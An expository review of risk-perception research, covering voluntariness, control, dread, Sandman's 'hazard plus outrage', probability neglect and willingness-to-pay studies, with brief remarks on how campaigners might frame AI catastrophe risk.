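Surgery and food preservatives are the most useful pair to compare, because people rated them as equally involuntary but dreaded surgery far more and judged it more than twice as risky. Surgery kills one patient at a time, so the potential for catastrophe can't explain the difference. Lack of control may explain it, since a patient under anaesthetic can do nothing to help herself, and the greater chance that a mishap is fatal may also contribute. People saw air travel as fairly voluntary but still dreaded it, presumably because a crash can kill everyone aboard and passengers can't prevent it.

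The pattern looks the same across all 30 activities. Dread correlated at 0.70 with lack of control and 0.68 with catastrophic potential, but only 0.39 with involuntariness, which was too weak to be reliable with so few activities. Involuntariness and lack of control correlated at 0.80. These figures favour the companions argument and suggest that lack of control is at least as important a companion as catastrophic potential.

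The three technologies Starr had put on his involuntary curve were motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Respondents rated the first two as more voluntary than involuntary, at 3.0 and 2.9 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. They rated electric power 4.2, slightly on the involuntary side.

Across the published averages for all 30 activities, the correlation between involuntariness and perceived risk is almost exactly zero. Without nuclear power it is about −0.2, so people judged the more voluntary activities slightly riskier. Much of the impression that people judge involuntary hazards to be riskier thus depends on one memorable example, nuclear power.

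Fox-Glassman and Weber got a different answer from a regression, a calculation that estimates the effect of one trait with the others held constant. In their model, each step towards involuntary on the seven-point scale added 10.2 points of perceived risk. This is the strongest evidence in the questionnaire studies that involuntariness itself affects perceived risk, but it is fragile. The model has nine overlapping predictors and only 30 activities, and involuntariness and lack of control nearly always go together, so the estimates of their separate effects depend on the few activities for which they differ. The model also implies that people judge an activity as riskier the more control they have over it, by 14.7 points a step, which is the opposite of what the dread map suggests. Because both estimates come from the same model, doubt about the control estimate is also a reason to doubt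 the one for involuntariness.

In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, dread risk explained more of the differences between activities than in 1978, and unknown risk explained less. Involuntariness loaded about equally on both factors, at 0.64 on unknown risk and 0.65 on dread risk. They note that this brings their result closer to the larger studies of the 1980s. But they used the same 30 activities as in 1978, so the change can't be due to a longer list. People may have changed their minds, or the factor that involuntariness loads on may shift easily when samples are this small. They say neither study had enough respondents to compare the results numerically.

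Their results on acceptable risk do not support Starr. The link between acceptable risk and benefit disappeared, with correlations slightly below zero in both groups. The correlation between acceptable risk and involuntariness, again calculated from the published averages, is about −0.1. Starr would predict a negative correlation, but this one is very weak for a preference he put at a factor of 1,000. The answers are also hard to interpret, because some are hard to believe as considered views. On average, those who had judged risks wanted skiing to be twelve times safer and handguns hardly safer at all, although they rated handguns as the riskiest item on the list.

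### Averages and individuals

All the correlations so far compare hazards, using average ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber, citing a 1997 paper by Claire Marris and three colleagues, concede that averages discard the differences between people and probably make each person's judgments look more consistent than they are. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised a related objection in 2002. The psychometric paradigm seemed to explain most of the variation in perceived risk, but in the famous studies this was variation between averages. The paradigm explained much less about why one person fears nuclear power and her neighbour doesn't.

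Slovic and colleagues had anticipated this problem and checked their own data for it. They correlated 95 lay people's ratings of the 30 hazards in two ways. First, they compared the hazards, using group averages. Second, they tested whether the people who rated a given hazard as, say, more dreaded also thought it riskier, and averaged the results across all 30 hazards. In the table, a positive figure for involuntariness means that a more involuntary hazard seemed riskier.

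| Correlation of perceived risk with | Across 30 hazards | Within one hazard, on average | Within nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntariness | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Fatal consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Wish for less risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Dread has a correlation of 0.68 with perceived risk when different hazards are compared, which accounts for 46% of the variation. Among people rating a single hazard, the correlation is 0.19, which accounts for less than 4%. Sjöberg's objection is therefore fair, because the larger figure describes differences between hazards and doesn't explain why two people disagree about the same one.

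The authors replied that careless answers and different habits in using a seven-point scale add noise to one person's ratings. The noise cancels out in an average, so correlations across individuals will look weak even if the theory is right. They also argued that a trait can't explain disagreement about risk if everyone rates the trait the same. If every respondent gave nuclear power a 7 for dread, the correlation between dread and perceived risk would be undefined, however much dread mattered to them.

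Their best evidence came from another team, Gardner and colleagues, who studied nuclear power alone in 1982 and recruited people who disagreed about it. The 367 respondents included members of the Sierra Club (an environmental group), carwash attendants, Rotary Club members and nuclear engineers. When the team compared these individuals, they found many of the same relationships that the earlier studies had found by comparing hazards. This suggests that the figures in the table are weak partly because the 95 people were so alike.

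These replies work well for dread and fatal consequences, which predict differences in perceived risk between hazards and, more weakly, between people. They work less well for involuntariness, which predicts very little of either. Among people rating the same hazard, its highest correlation with perceived risk was 0.32, for pesticides, which is about a tenth of the variation. Even there, the cause could run the other way, because someone who already believes that pesticides cause cancer may resent them more and therefore rate them as more involuntary.

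Another worry is that the researchers chose which traits people rated. Everyone had to rate how voluntary each hazard was, including people who might never have thought about that. When Earle and Lindell asked open-ended questions about industrial plants, their respondents showed no spontaneous concern for future generations, although people had given firm ratings on that trait when given a scale for it. It would be useful to know how many people bring up consent without prompting.

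The method may also miss some of what people object to. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued in 1982 that public fights about risk are really about whether the institutions making the decisions are legitimate and distribute hazards and benefits fairly. Slovic and his colleagues called this view cynical. But a man who thinks a chemical plant is fairly safe may still be furious that the company never consulted the town, and asking him how risky the plant is would not reveal his anger.

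### Redescribing one hazard

A consent message changes how people think about one hazard, whereas the psychometric studies compare different hazards. An invented example shows why those studies can't settle what the message will do. Suppose people rate four hazards, including a dam, and the involuntary ones also happen to be the catastrophic ones. Residents living below the dam then receive a leaflet pointing out that nobody asked them before building it. The leaflet raises their rating of the dam's involuntariness from 6 to 7 but changes nothing else about the dam, including how catastrophic a failure would be.

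| Invented hazard | Involuntary | Catastrophic | Perceived risk if people react only to catastrophe | Perceived risk if people react only to involuntariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ferry | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical works | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Dam | 6 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Dam after the leaflet | 7 | 6 | 60 | 70 |

The two explanations predict identical ratings in the first four rows, and involuntariness correlates perfectly with perceived risk under both. Surveying more people about the same four hazards would therefore not show which explanation is right. The predictions differ only for the leaflet, which raises perceived risk by ten points if people react to involuntariness but has no effect if they react to catastrophe.

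A weak correlation can mislead too, because it can hide a real effect. Suppose people add ten points to the risk rating of any hazard they did not choose. They could still rate the chosen hazards as riskier if the involuntary ones on the list are mostly mild, such as food colouring, and the chosen ones are mostly deadly, such as motorcycling. The near-zero correlations in the real studies count against the simple claim that people judge imposed hazards to be the riskiest, but they don't rule out that telling people a particular hazard was imposed changes how risky they think it is.

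To get around this problem, Slovic and colleagues proposed that researchers invent hazards and vary each trait independently, so that catastrophic potential, for example, would not always come with dread or scientific uncertainty. Researchers could also show the same descriptions to two groups, telling one group that each description was of a different hazard and the other that each was a different person's view of a single hazard. If both groups weighed the traits in the same way, results from comparing hazards would also apply to people's disagreements about a single hazard. Slovic and colleagues warned that some of the invented combinations might not exist in reality and that people could find them hard to judge. One such combination would be a catastrophe that all its victims had freely chosen to risk.

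## Experiments and trade-off studies on choice and control

Psychologists have often used "control" to mean both choosing a risk and influencing what happens afterwards. Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007), in *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception*, thought this hid an important difference. They used "volition" for choice over exposure to the risk, which is the same as voluntariness, and kept "control" for influence over the outcome. In three studies of risky behaviour, including taking ecstasy and having unsafe sex, people judged a risk smaller if they could influence the outcome, but larger if they had freely chosen to run it.

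Nordgren and colleagues found that choice made a risk seem greater, the opposite of what one would expect from reading Starr to mean that imposed risks frighten people more. They explain the result by anticipated regret. A woman who decides to take an ecstasy tablet at a party can imagine being in hospital the next day and blaming herself for taking it. On this account, the prospect of self-blame makes her risk feel greater than that of a woman who fears a stranger will spike her drink, even if the drug and the dose are the same. The role of regret is harder to establish than the effect of choice, since people may also expect to regret a behaviour because they already think it dangerous.

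Starr wrote about the risks people accept, while Nordgren and colleagues measured how large a risk seems, so their finding doesn't directly contradict his. It does conflict with Fox-Glassman and Weber's fragile regression, in which both effects had the opposite sign. Nordgren and colleagues' studies are the better evidence because they were designed around the distinction between choice and control. Still, many people expect to regret taking drugs or having unsafe sex, and someone who chooses to cycle to work may not expect to regret it.

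If the result holds more widely, telling people that a risk was forced on them removes one reason for them to think it large, because they would have no choice of their own to regret. It could still make them less willing to accept the risk. Telling them that they can do nothing to protect themselves should make the risk seem larger, because people perceive more risk when they lack control.

### Neighbours of a copper smelter

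Evidence on tolerance comes from people living with a hazard. Baird (1986), in *Tolerance for Environmental Health Risks*, studied residents who attended public hearings about an arsenic-emitting copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington. The hearings concerned proposed air pollution standards. About 80% of the residents attending filled in his questionnaire, and he analysed 347 responses.

Residents tolerated the risk more if they regarded their exposure as voluntary and if they saw benefits in the smelter. Their tolerance was also related to their environmental attitudes and to whether they accepted that they were personally vulnerable. It had little relation to their knowledge of the official risk estimates or to how far they lived from the smelter.

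Starr would predict this pattern, but Baird did not vary anything, so he could not tell whether seeing the risk as voluntary made residents more tolerant of it or the reverse. Residents who already tolerated the smoke, perhaps because they valued the smelter's jobs, may have been more likely to describe living nearby as a choice, while those who hated it may have felt trapped. People who attend hearings also tend to have stronger views than those who stay at home.

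Trust is another possible explanation. Trust in the regulators could have led a resident both to tolerate the smelter and to feel less imposed upon. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) found that trust in the competence of authorities is associated with how people judge the risks and benefits of many hazards. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, set out to replicate that work and examine whether perceived control also plays a part. They name AI, along with pandemics and climate change, as a threat so complex that laypeople may have to rely on experts.

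### Equal harm from people and from nature

When a campaigner says that a company imposed a risk, she is also saying that people caused it. Her audience may object to the human cause even if they would have had no more choice about a natural hazard. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) tested this in four experiments in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*. In one comparison, more than 1,200 birds died, either after a leak on an oil platform or after oil seeped naturally through cracks in the sea floor (wording from Siegrist's 2018 lecture slides).

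Participants judged the deaths more harshly when humans had caused the spill. They also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power, even though they had received identical risk information about both. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute both results to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a hazard by the feelings it arouses. In their analysis, participants' feelings about the spill accounted for the whole difference in judgments between the two causes.

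Newer work supports the affect heuristic. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) replicated an experiment from 2000 in which people who learned that a technology had large benefits came to think it less risky, although they had received no information about its risk.

Siegrist and Sütterlin call the reaction a bias because 1,200 birds are dead in both cases. That is right if we judge only how bad the deaths are. But a leak on a platform also suggests that somebody was careless and that other platforms may leak, so a reader could reasonably think the whole event worse.

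Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly students, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes. The two misfortunes in each pair had the same outcome, but one had a natural cause and the other an artificial one. Asked about equally severe electrical burns, 86 people preferred to get them from lightning and 28 from a power line, while the rest had no preference. Yet 127 thought lightning was scarier, and 117 thought it was more unfair. In a second group of 91, more people felt outrage at the power line than at lightning (55 to 16), even though most of the first group had found lightning scarier.

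The lung cancer pair comes closest to a test of choice, because most smokers chose to start smoking and nobody chooses their genes. The students thought cancer from a genetic cause more unfair than cancer from smoking, by 174 to 3, but still preferred the genetic cause, by 81 to 44. Anticipated regret would explain this preference, because a smoker with cancer can blame herself. A liking for natural causes would also explain it, and is closer to Rudski and colleagues' interpretation. Across all ten pairs, how unfair people thought the artificial causes were had almost no correlation with how strongly they preferred the natural ones.

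### Saving one life or another

American regulators have spent far more to prevent some deaths than others. Subramanian and Cropper (2000), in *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs*, cite a cost of $20,000 to $90,000 for each year of life saved by annual mammograms for women over 50, and about $5 million for each year saved by a rule limiting benzene in the air. Someone applying Starr's reasoning could infer from these figures that Americans value saving a year of life from benzene 56 to 250 times as much as saving one from breast cancer.

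Subramanian and Cropper surveyed the public instead. In late 1993 their interviewers telephoned a random sample of American households and completed 1,013 interviews. Each respondent considered two pairs of programmes for a state other than their own. Each pair contained one programme that reduced pollution or other environmental exposure and one public health measure, such as screening or vaccination. Respondents first chose between them assuming that both cost the same and saved the same number of lives. The interviewer then made the rejected programme more attractive, for example by saying it would save 100 times as many lives, and asked whether they would change their minds.

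The table gives the results for all six pairs. The third column is the number of lives the public health programme would have to save to match 100 lives saved by the environmental one, for the median respondent. The last column is the share of respondents who still chose the environmental programme at the most extreme ratio offered.

| Public health programme / environmental programme | Chose environmental when lives were equal | Lives needed to match 100 | Stayed with environmental at the extreme |
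|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking education / industrial air pollution | 55% | 159 | 21% (at 100 times the lives) |
| Colon cancer screening / drinking water | 54% | 107 | 27% (at 100 times) |
| Dual airbags / car emissions | 54% | 83 | 30% (at 100 times) |
| Pneumonia vaccine / industrial air pollution | 63% | 162 | 15% (at 300 times) |
| Home radon control / workplace smoking ban | 65% | 206 | 13% (at 100 times) |
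| Home radon control / pesticide ban on fruit | 72% | 213 | 16% (at 500 times) |

Even in the last pair, a life saved by the environmental programme was worth only about two saved by the other. Under Starr's factor of 1,000, a woman might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from a hobby but only one in a million from a factory that benefits her equally, so she counts the factory's risk as a thousand times worse. If she judged public programmes in the same way, she would rather save one neighbour of the factory than 999 people who share her hobby, a preference far stronger than the median respondent's.

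These ratios also reflect every other difference between the programmes. Many people who chose pollution control mentioned cleaner air or less acid rain, which have value even if nobody's life is at stake. So the premium for involuntary deaths alone could be even smaller.

### How much choice weighed

To separate the reasons, Subramanian and Cropper had respondents rate the programmes and the risks on ten-point scales. Their model multiplies the number of lives a programme saves by each rating raised to its own power, and they estimated the powers from people's choices. A power of 0 means the rating makes no difference, and a power of 1 means doubling the rating counts as much as doubling the lives saved.

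The right-hand column of the next table shows the largest effect each rating could have if it moved from one end of the scale to the other. This is calculated as ten raised to the estimated power.

| Rating | Estimated power | Largest possible effect on the value of a life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the risk | 1.52 | 33 times |
| Whether government should act on it | 0.77 | 5.8 times |
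| Fairness of the funding | 0.30 | 2 times |
| Difficulty of avoiding the risk | 0.28 | 1.9 times |
| How little people are to blame for the risk | 0.05 | 1.1 times |

Subramanian and Cropper use the last row as their measure of voluntariness, and its effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Even allowing for the usual margin of error, the largest possible effect is only a factor of about 1.5. A factor of 1,000 would need a power of 3.

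But blame is a poor measure of choice. For smoking, the interviewer asked how much young people are to blame, and a respondent could think that teenagers choose to smoke and still blame the tobacco companies. The interviewer also asked how easy it is for young people to control whether they start, an item labelled "controllability". This is a better measure of voluntariness because it is about avoiding exposure, and its weight was clearly above zero. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people give some extra weight to risks that are hard to avoid, and strong evidence that for most people the extra weight is modest.

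The two ratings were highly correlated, which could have hidden an effect of blame. Subramanian and Cropper checked for this by leaving out each rating in turn, and the estimate for the other hardly changed.

The people who never switched are harder to explain. In the first three pairs, between 21% and 30% kept the pollution programme when the alternative would save 100 times as many lives. No finite premium was large enough for them, so even Starr's factor would be too small. Subramanian and Cropper doubt that these people disbelieved the numbers, because respondents' comments suggested they had accepted the terms of the question. But about 13% of those who first chose smoking education also kept it when pollution control would save 50 times as many lives. At least part of the refusal to switch may therefore reflect reluctance to change an answer or a dislike of trading lives at all.

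Respondents also reacted to whether a programme saved more lives but paid little attention to how many more. The share choosing the better programme did not rise steadily with the ratio of lives saved. The exact figures in the first table are therefore doubtful, but probably not so far off that a factor of two could really be a factor of a thousand.

Subramanian and Cropper thought the huge gaps in official spending came mainly from the way governments make decisions. Legislators vote for taxes to fund public health and can see the cost, whereas firms and their customers pay for environmental rules, and nobody has to compare the two. This makes it hard to infer people's preferences from public spending, which in this case implies a premium dozens of times larger than the one people gave when asked.

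### A premium for the Underground

In Britain, economists have asked people how much they would pay for safer transport. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) explain the method in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own risk of death this year by one in 100,000. This would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay £2 million, so the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million.

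Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, used this approach to compare the London Underground with the roads. They found that the value placed on safety should be about half as high again for the Underground. The whole premium seemed to come from control, voluntariness and responsibility, and the possibility of a large accident appeared to contribute nothing.

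This counts against the suggestion in *Facts and Fears* that people want strict standards for involuntary hazards because such hazards are often catastrophic. It doesn't, however, show that choice explains the premium. An Underground passenger has usually chosen to travel, much as a driver has, but she can't steer or brake. Her lack of control and the railway's responsibility for her safety could together account for the premium.

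A 50% premium is also within the range that question wording can produce. In a 1982 British survey described by Jones-Lee and Spackman, 1,103 people said what they would pay for a car safety feature. When the feature cut the yearly risk of death by 2 in 100,000, their average answer implied a value of £2.21 million per death prevented. When it cut the risk by 5 in 100,000, the value fell to £1.21 million. The first value is 1.8 times the second, although the deaths were of the same kind. Leaving aside those who would pay nothing, more than a third of the sample offered the same amount for both reductions.

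In 2002, Susan Chilton and colleagues, including Jones-Lee and Loomes, compared deaths on the roads with deaths on the railways, in fires at home and in fires in public places. People perceived these hazards quite differently but placed similar values on preventing a death from each. This is evidence against a large general premium on preventing involuntary or dreaded deaths.

In two surveys, one face to face and one over the internet, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) found that people put more value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system than deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour (*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*). This difference concerns blame rather than choice, since a passenger on a train that derails and a man who runs across the tracks for a dare both chose to be there, but only the man is at fault. Subramanian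 and Cropper found almost no effect of blame, and suggest that their respondents may have seen excuses for the people in their examples. Few people would hold a child who takes up smoking as responsible as an adult on a railway line.

### What "involuntary" stands for

In his 1997 article *Bad Deaths*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that regulators should be wary of the category of involuntary risk. Whether a risk is voluntary is a matter of degree. A family in a smoggy city could move away, and a worker in a dangerous factory could resign. People call these risks involuntary because moving or resigning would mean giving up a great deal, and call skiing voluntary because staying at home means giving up little. In other cases "involuntary" means that people didn't know about the danger, or that it falls unfairly on some group, such as the poor.

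On this view, a regulator who gives extra weight to involuntary deaths is using a vague label for facts he could examine directly. If a factory's neighbours don't know about its emissions, he can inform them. If they know but can't afford to move, he has a reason to spend more on protecting them. Once he has allowed for ignorance, unfairness and how hard the risk is to avoid, he should not add more weight because the risk is involuntary, since that would count the same concerns twice.

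Baird's findings fit the first part of this argument well. Residents near the same smelter disagreed about whether their exposure was voluntary, which would be odd if "voluntary" described a simple fact. Subramanian and Cropper's estimates also fit, since difficulty of avoidance and fair funding both had some weight, while blame had almost none.

Slovic and Fischhoff trust the public's categories more. In his 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic argued that laypeople may lack information about a hazard, but that their idea of risk is richer than that of experts and includes legitimate concerns experts leave out. Measuring risk by expected deaths is itself a choice about what matters, and a person can understand the death toll and still care whether the victims had any say.

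Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, applies this to regulation. He doubts that a single level of acceptable risk exists, because people accept or reject courses of action, with their benefits and alternatives, and never a risk alone. He proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, not just in total. Under many cost-benefit analyses, a project passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do.

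To show why the average is not enough, he describes two people who live beside a plant. One is a middle-aged worker who chose his house because it was cheap and spared him an unpleasant commute. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. A rule that only limits the risk at the plant's boundary treats them alike, although the worker benefits from accepting the risk and the child may get nothing.

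Sunstein could accept almost all of this example. The child's parents can't afford to leave and she gets no benefit, so the unfairness and the cost of avoiding the risk explain what is wrong without a separate appeal to involuntariness. Fischhoff's criterion doesn't require anyone's permission either. A plant built in secret would meet it if every neighbour benefited overall.

The main disagreement is about how people make the decision. Fischhoff writes that people "quite legitimately" care about the process as much as the result. He warns that his own criterion would aggravate a controversy if officials offered it as a substitute for an acceptable political process. He also rules out asking every citizen about every technology, since some pollutants reach everybody on earth and a proper interview about the trade-offs takes a long time. His compromise is to interview some people carefully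 about the kinds of trade-off they would accept, and to leave the final decision to politics. Individuals would not have the right to refuse that patients have.

To support Sunstein, an experiment would have to show that people stop caring whether they were asked once it holds constant how hard the risk is to avoid, what people are told about it and how the benefits are distributed. It could describe two towns that each get a chemical plant with the same risk. Every household in both towns gets the same tax rebate, the same leaflet about the danger and the same offer to pay for moving house. In one town the company held a vote and won it, and in the other it started building without asking. If people judged the two plants equally acceptable, the complaint about consent would look like a proxy for other things.

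If participants objected more to the second plant, Slovic and Fischhoff would still need to measure how dangerous people thought each plant was. People might suspect that a company that avoids a vote also cuts corners on safety, and so be objecting to a higher risk. The researchers would also have to tell participants what would happen if the plant were blocked, such as ten more deaths somewhere else, and see whether they still objected. If they did, the objection would be hard to dismiss as a mistake in reasoning, though Sunstein could still argue that a government should not accept that many deaths to honor it.

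Subramanian and Cropper told people how many lives would be lost by following their preference. Most then changed their preference, but a minority kept it. Every programme in the survey was a proposal for a government to adopt, and the survey never varied whether the people at risk had a say, so we can't tell from the answers how much consent matters in itself.

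## Experiments on stated probabilities and on public anger

Peter Sandman, a risk consultant who taught at Rutgers University, distinguishes two things people respond to in a risk, hazard and outrage. Hazard is the probability of harm multiplied by its magnitude. Outrage covers everything else that makes people angry or alarmed, such as distrusting the officials in charge or having no say in decisions. A factory whose smoke kills one neighbour in a century poses a small hazard, but it may cause great outrage if the owner lied about the smoke.

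Sandman counts voluntariness among the causes of outrage, along with familiarity and dread. In his terms, a probability message gives information about hazard, and a consent message tries to raise outrage. He developed the idea to help agencies and companies calm people down, so a campaigner would be using it in reverse. His slogan, "Risk = Hazard + Outrage", has no units, so the campaigner can't use it to work out how much outrage equals a tenfold increase in hazard. That would require varying both in the same experiment.

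### News stories about leaking chemicals

*Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) describes three experiments in which New Jersey residents read invented newspaper stories and judged the danger.

In the first experiment, 86 people read about barrels of chemical waste in a small town. In one version, a state official shared what he knew and admitted there was a small risk. In the other, he released some facts only after repeated questioning and suggested that residents were silly to worry. The second version raised the share of readers who said they would feel angry from 42.5% to 84.8%. But it raised the average risk rating only from 4.2 to 4.6 on a six-point scale, which could have been chance. A second story, about a planned incinerator, produced an even smaller difference.

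In the second experiment, the researchers made the official's behaviour more extreme, added furious townspeople to one version, and had 156 new readers answer from memory. The average rating was 2.7 with the good official and 5.0 with the bad one. That difference is by far the largest effect in the series, but the two versions also differed in their facts. The good official handed out a list of every chemical in the barrels, while the bad one refused to name them because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway". The reporter in the second case added that the exact contents were still unknown. Readers who fear unidentified chemicals more than listed ones are reacting to the hazard as well as to the official's rudeness.

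The third experiment compared outrage with hazard directly. Each of 595 residents read one of five versions of a story in which lightning ruptures a tank and spills a cleaning solvent, a suspected carcinogen, onto nearby lawns. Four versions described a small spill, with officials behaving well or badly and more or less technical detail. The fifth described a far more serious spill with officials behaving well. *Testing the Role of Technical Information in Public Risk Perception* (Johnson, Sandman and Miller, 1992) also reports the experiment and reprints some of the stories.

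| Detail in the story | Small spill | Serious spill |
|---|---|---|
| Families within a mile | about 6 | about 200 |
| Wells possibly contaminated | 2 at most | 200 |
| Solvent in puddles, compared with the drinking-water limit | 5 times | 100 times |
| Extra cancer risk from a lifetime of drinking water at the limit | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 10,000 |

The researchers multiplied the differences in toxicity, exposure and number of people exposed. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the serious spill was about 80,000 times worse than the small one, and Sandman and colleagues estimated about 100,000 times. The only probability printed in the stories was the cancer risk, which differed by a factor of 100. Readers would have had to work out the other differences from the descriptions of the puddles and wells. A family worried about its own well has no reason to multiply by the number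 of other families. For that family, the serious spill was about 2,000 times worse, with 100 times the toxicity and 20 times the concentration.

The researchers added up each reader's answers to three six-point questions about how serious and important the risk was and how worried the reader would be. The total, which could range from 3 to 18, averaged 13.4 when the official behaved well and 14.2 when he behaved badly. The difference is about a quarter of a point per question, or about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ), which is conventionally considered small. The serious spill had no reliable effect on the total, but it raised answers to the question about seriousness by a little under a third of a standard deviation.

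Sandman later wrote that outrage in the experiment affected perceived seriousness "more than five orders of magnitude of actual seriousness". Johnson and colleagues called the effect of outrage "strong", while the 1993 paper, by the same three authors and a fourth, called it significant but small. "Small" is more accurate because the official's conduct accounted for just under 1% of the variation in perceived risk after the researchers controlled for readers' age, sex, education and general aversion to risk.

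The claim that outrage had more effect than seriousness is also weaker than it looks. Almost 500 readers contributed to the comparison of good and bad conduct, but only about 100 read about the serious spill, so the researchers were more likely to miss a real effect of seriousness. Even readers of the mildest version answered, on average, between "serious" and "very serious", which left limited room for higher answers. In the version of the serious spill that Johnson and colleagues reprint, the official still says he does not expect any wells to be seriously contaminated. Each reader saw only one cancer risk, and few people know whether 1 in 10,000 is a high risk without another number to compare it with.

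The stories also don't isolate consent. None of those that Sandman and colleagues reprint mentions whether residents had agreed to live near the tank. The good official promised to test wells, reconsider safety rules and send someone to check on the neighbours. The bad one called the accident a fluke, left residents to arrange their own well tests and said that asking them about symptoms might provoke hysteria. The closest neighbour was "impressed" in one version and "furious" in the other. Sandman and colleagues acknowledge that they varied several kinds of conduct at once, and that separating these from one another and from voluntariness would take further experiments. Some of the official's conduct also changed the hazard, because a family is in more danger if nobody tests its well.

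One minor result was that people who read about the serious spill judged the official's conduct less appropriate than did people who read about the small one, although he behaved the same way in both. The greater danger apparently made his conduct look worse. If that holds for consent, campaigners who complain that nobody asked the public will get a stronger response from people who already think the danger is large.

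These few experiments make up much of the direct evidence for Sandman's view. In an introduction to the online version of *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, he says his conviction comes from two decades of consulting and "a scant handful of empirical research studies".

### Strong feelings and small chances

Readers in the solvent experiment may have ignored the odds because cancer frightened them. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that it is strongest for outcomes that stir people's feelings. On their account, even a slight chance of such an outcome brings hope or fear, and a greater chance adds relatively little to that feeling.

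In one of their experiments, people said what they would pay to avoid a possible loss. When the loss was $20, the typical answer was $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. When the loss was a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10. The probability therefore affected people's answers much more when they stood to lose money than when they faced pain.

In another experiment, 40 people made an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Of the 20 who were certain to get whichever they chose, 7 chose the kiss, compared with 14 of the 20 who had only a 1% chance of getting it.

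Sunstein's (2002) *Probability Neglect* applied the idea to regulation. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900 may just be cautious, but if she would also pay $100 when the chance is 1 in 100,000, she is ignoring the probability. Sunstein worries that voters ignore probability in the same way when a risk frightens them, and that governments then spend heavily on dangers that will almost certainly never happen.

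He and the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser asked students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. According to Reason's *Fear Factor*, students offered four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after reading an emotional account of the disease. When the account was vivid, a tenfold difference in the risk did not change what they would pay.

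The kiss experiment did not replicate in a much larger study. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave the choice to 7,218 people. The share choosing the kiss was 47% when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The original result had depended on the choices of seven people. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the paper's experiments.

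This failure counts against the general theory, but Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, and imagining a kiss is a poor test of how people respond to fear. Some physiological evidence fits the theory better. In a 1975 study by Elliott, people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%. Hsee and Rottenstreich made a related claim, that people pay less attention to the value of something emotionally appealing than to a sum of cash, but replications have had mixed results (FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*).

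Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often matter to people, though less than economists' theories predict when emotions are strong. He expects people to give the odds more weight once they see what they lose by ignoring them. He also allows that concentrating on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability to a danger. If Hinton is right that nobody knows how to estimate the risk from AI, listeners who disregard his 10% estimate are not clearly making a mistake.

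Given probability neglect, we would expect people to respond to a terrifying account of AI in much the same way whether the stated chance is 5% or 20%. Whether a complaint about consent would also make people less sensitive to the probability is a separate question. Sunstein and Zeckhauser suggest that indignation at risks imposed by others adds to people's overreaction. But their arsenic experiment varied how vividly they described the cancer, not who was to blame for it, and fear of a painful death is a different emotion from anger at a company.

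### One risk, several numbers

A speaker who states a probability also has to choose the period it covers. Slovic and colleagues show how much this matters with seat belts, which many American drivers did not wear around 1980. A fatal accident happened about once in every 3.5 million trips a person made by car, so a driver going to the shops could reasonably think buckling up was not worth the trouble.

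Over 50 years of driving, however, she makes about 40,000 trips. Dividing 40,000 by 3.5 million gives 0.011, so her chance of dying in a car is roughly 1 in 100. Disabling injuries are more common, at one in every 100,000 trips. Her chance of avoiding a disabling injury on every trip is 0.99999 to the power of 40,000, or 0.67, so she has a 33% chance of at least one.

In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts and air bags than people who considered a single trip. Slovic and colleagues did not know whether the change in attitude would last or lead anyone to wear a seat belt.

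A campaigner can do the same with AI. If Hinton's 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade were spread evenly over the period, it would be about 1% a year, or 1 in 35,000 a day. All three numbers describe the same danger, but the daily one sounds small enough to ignore.

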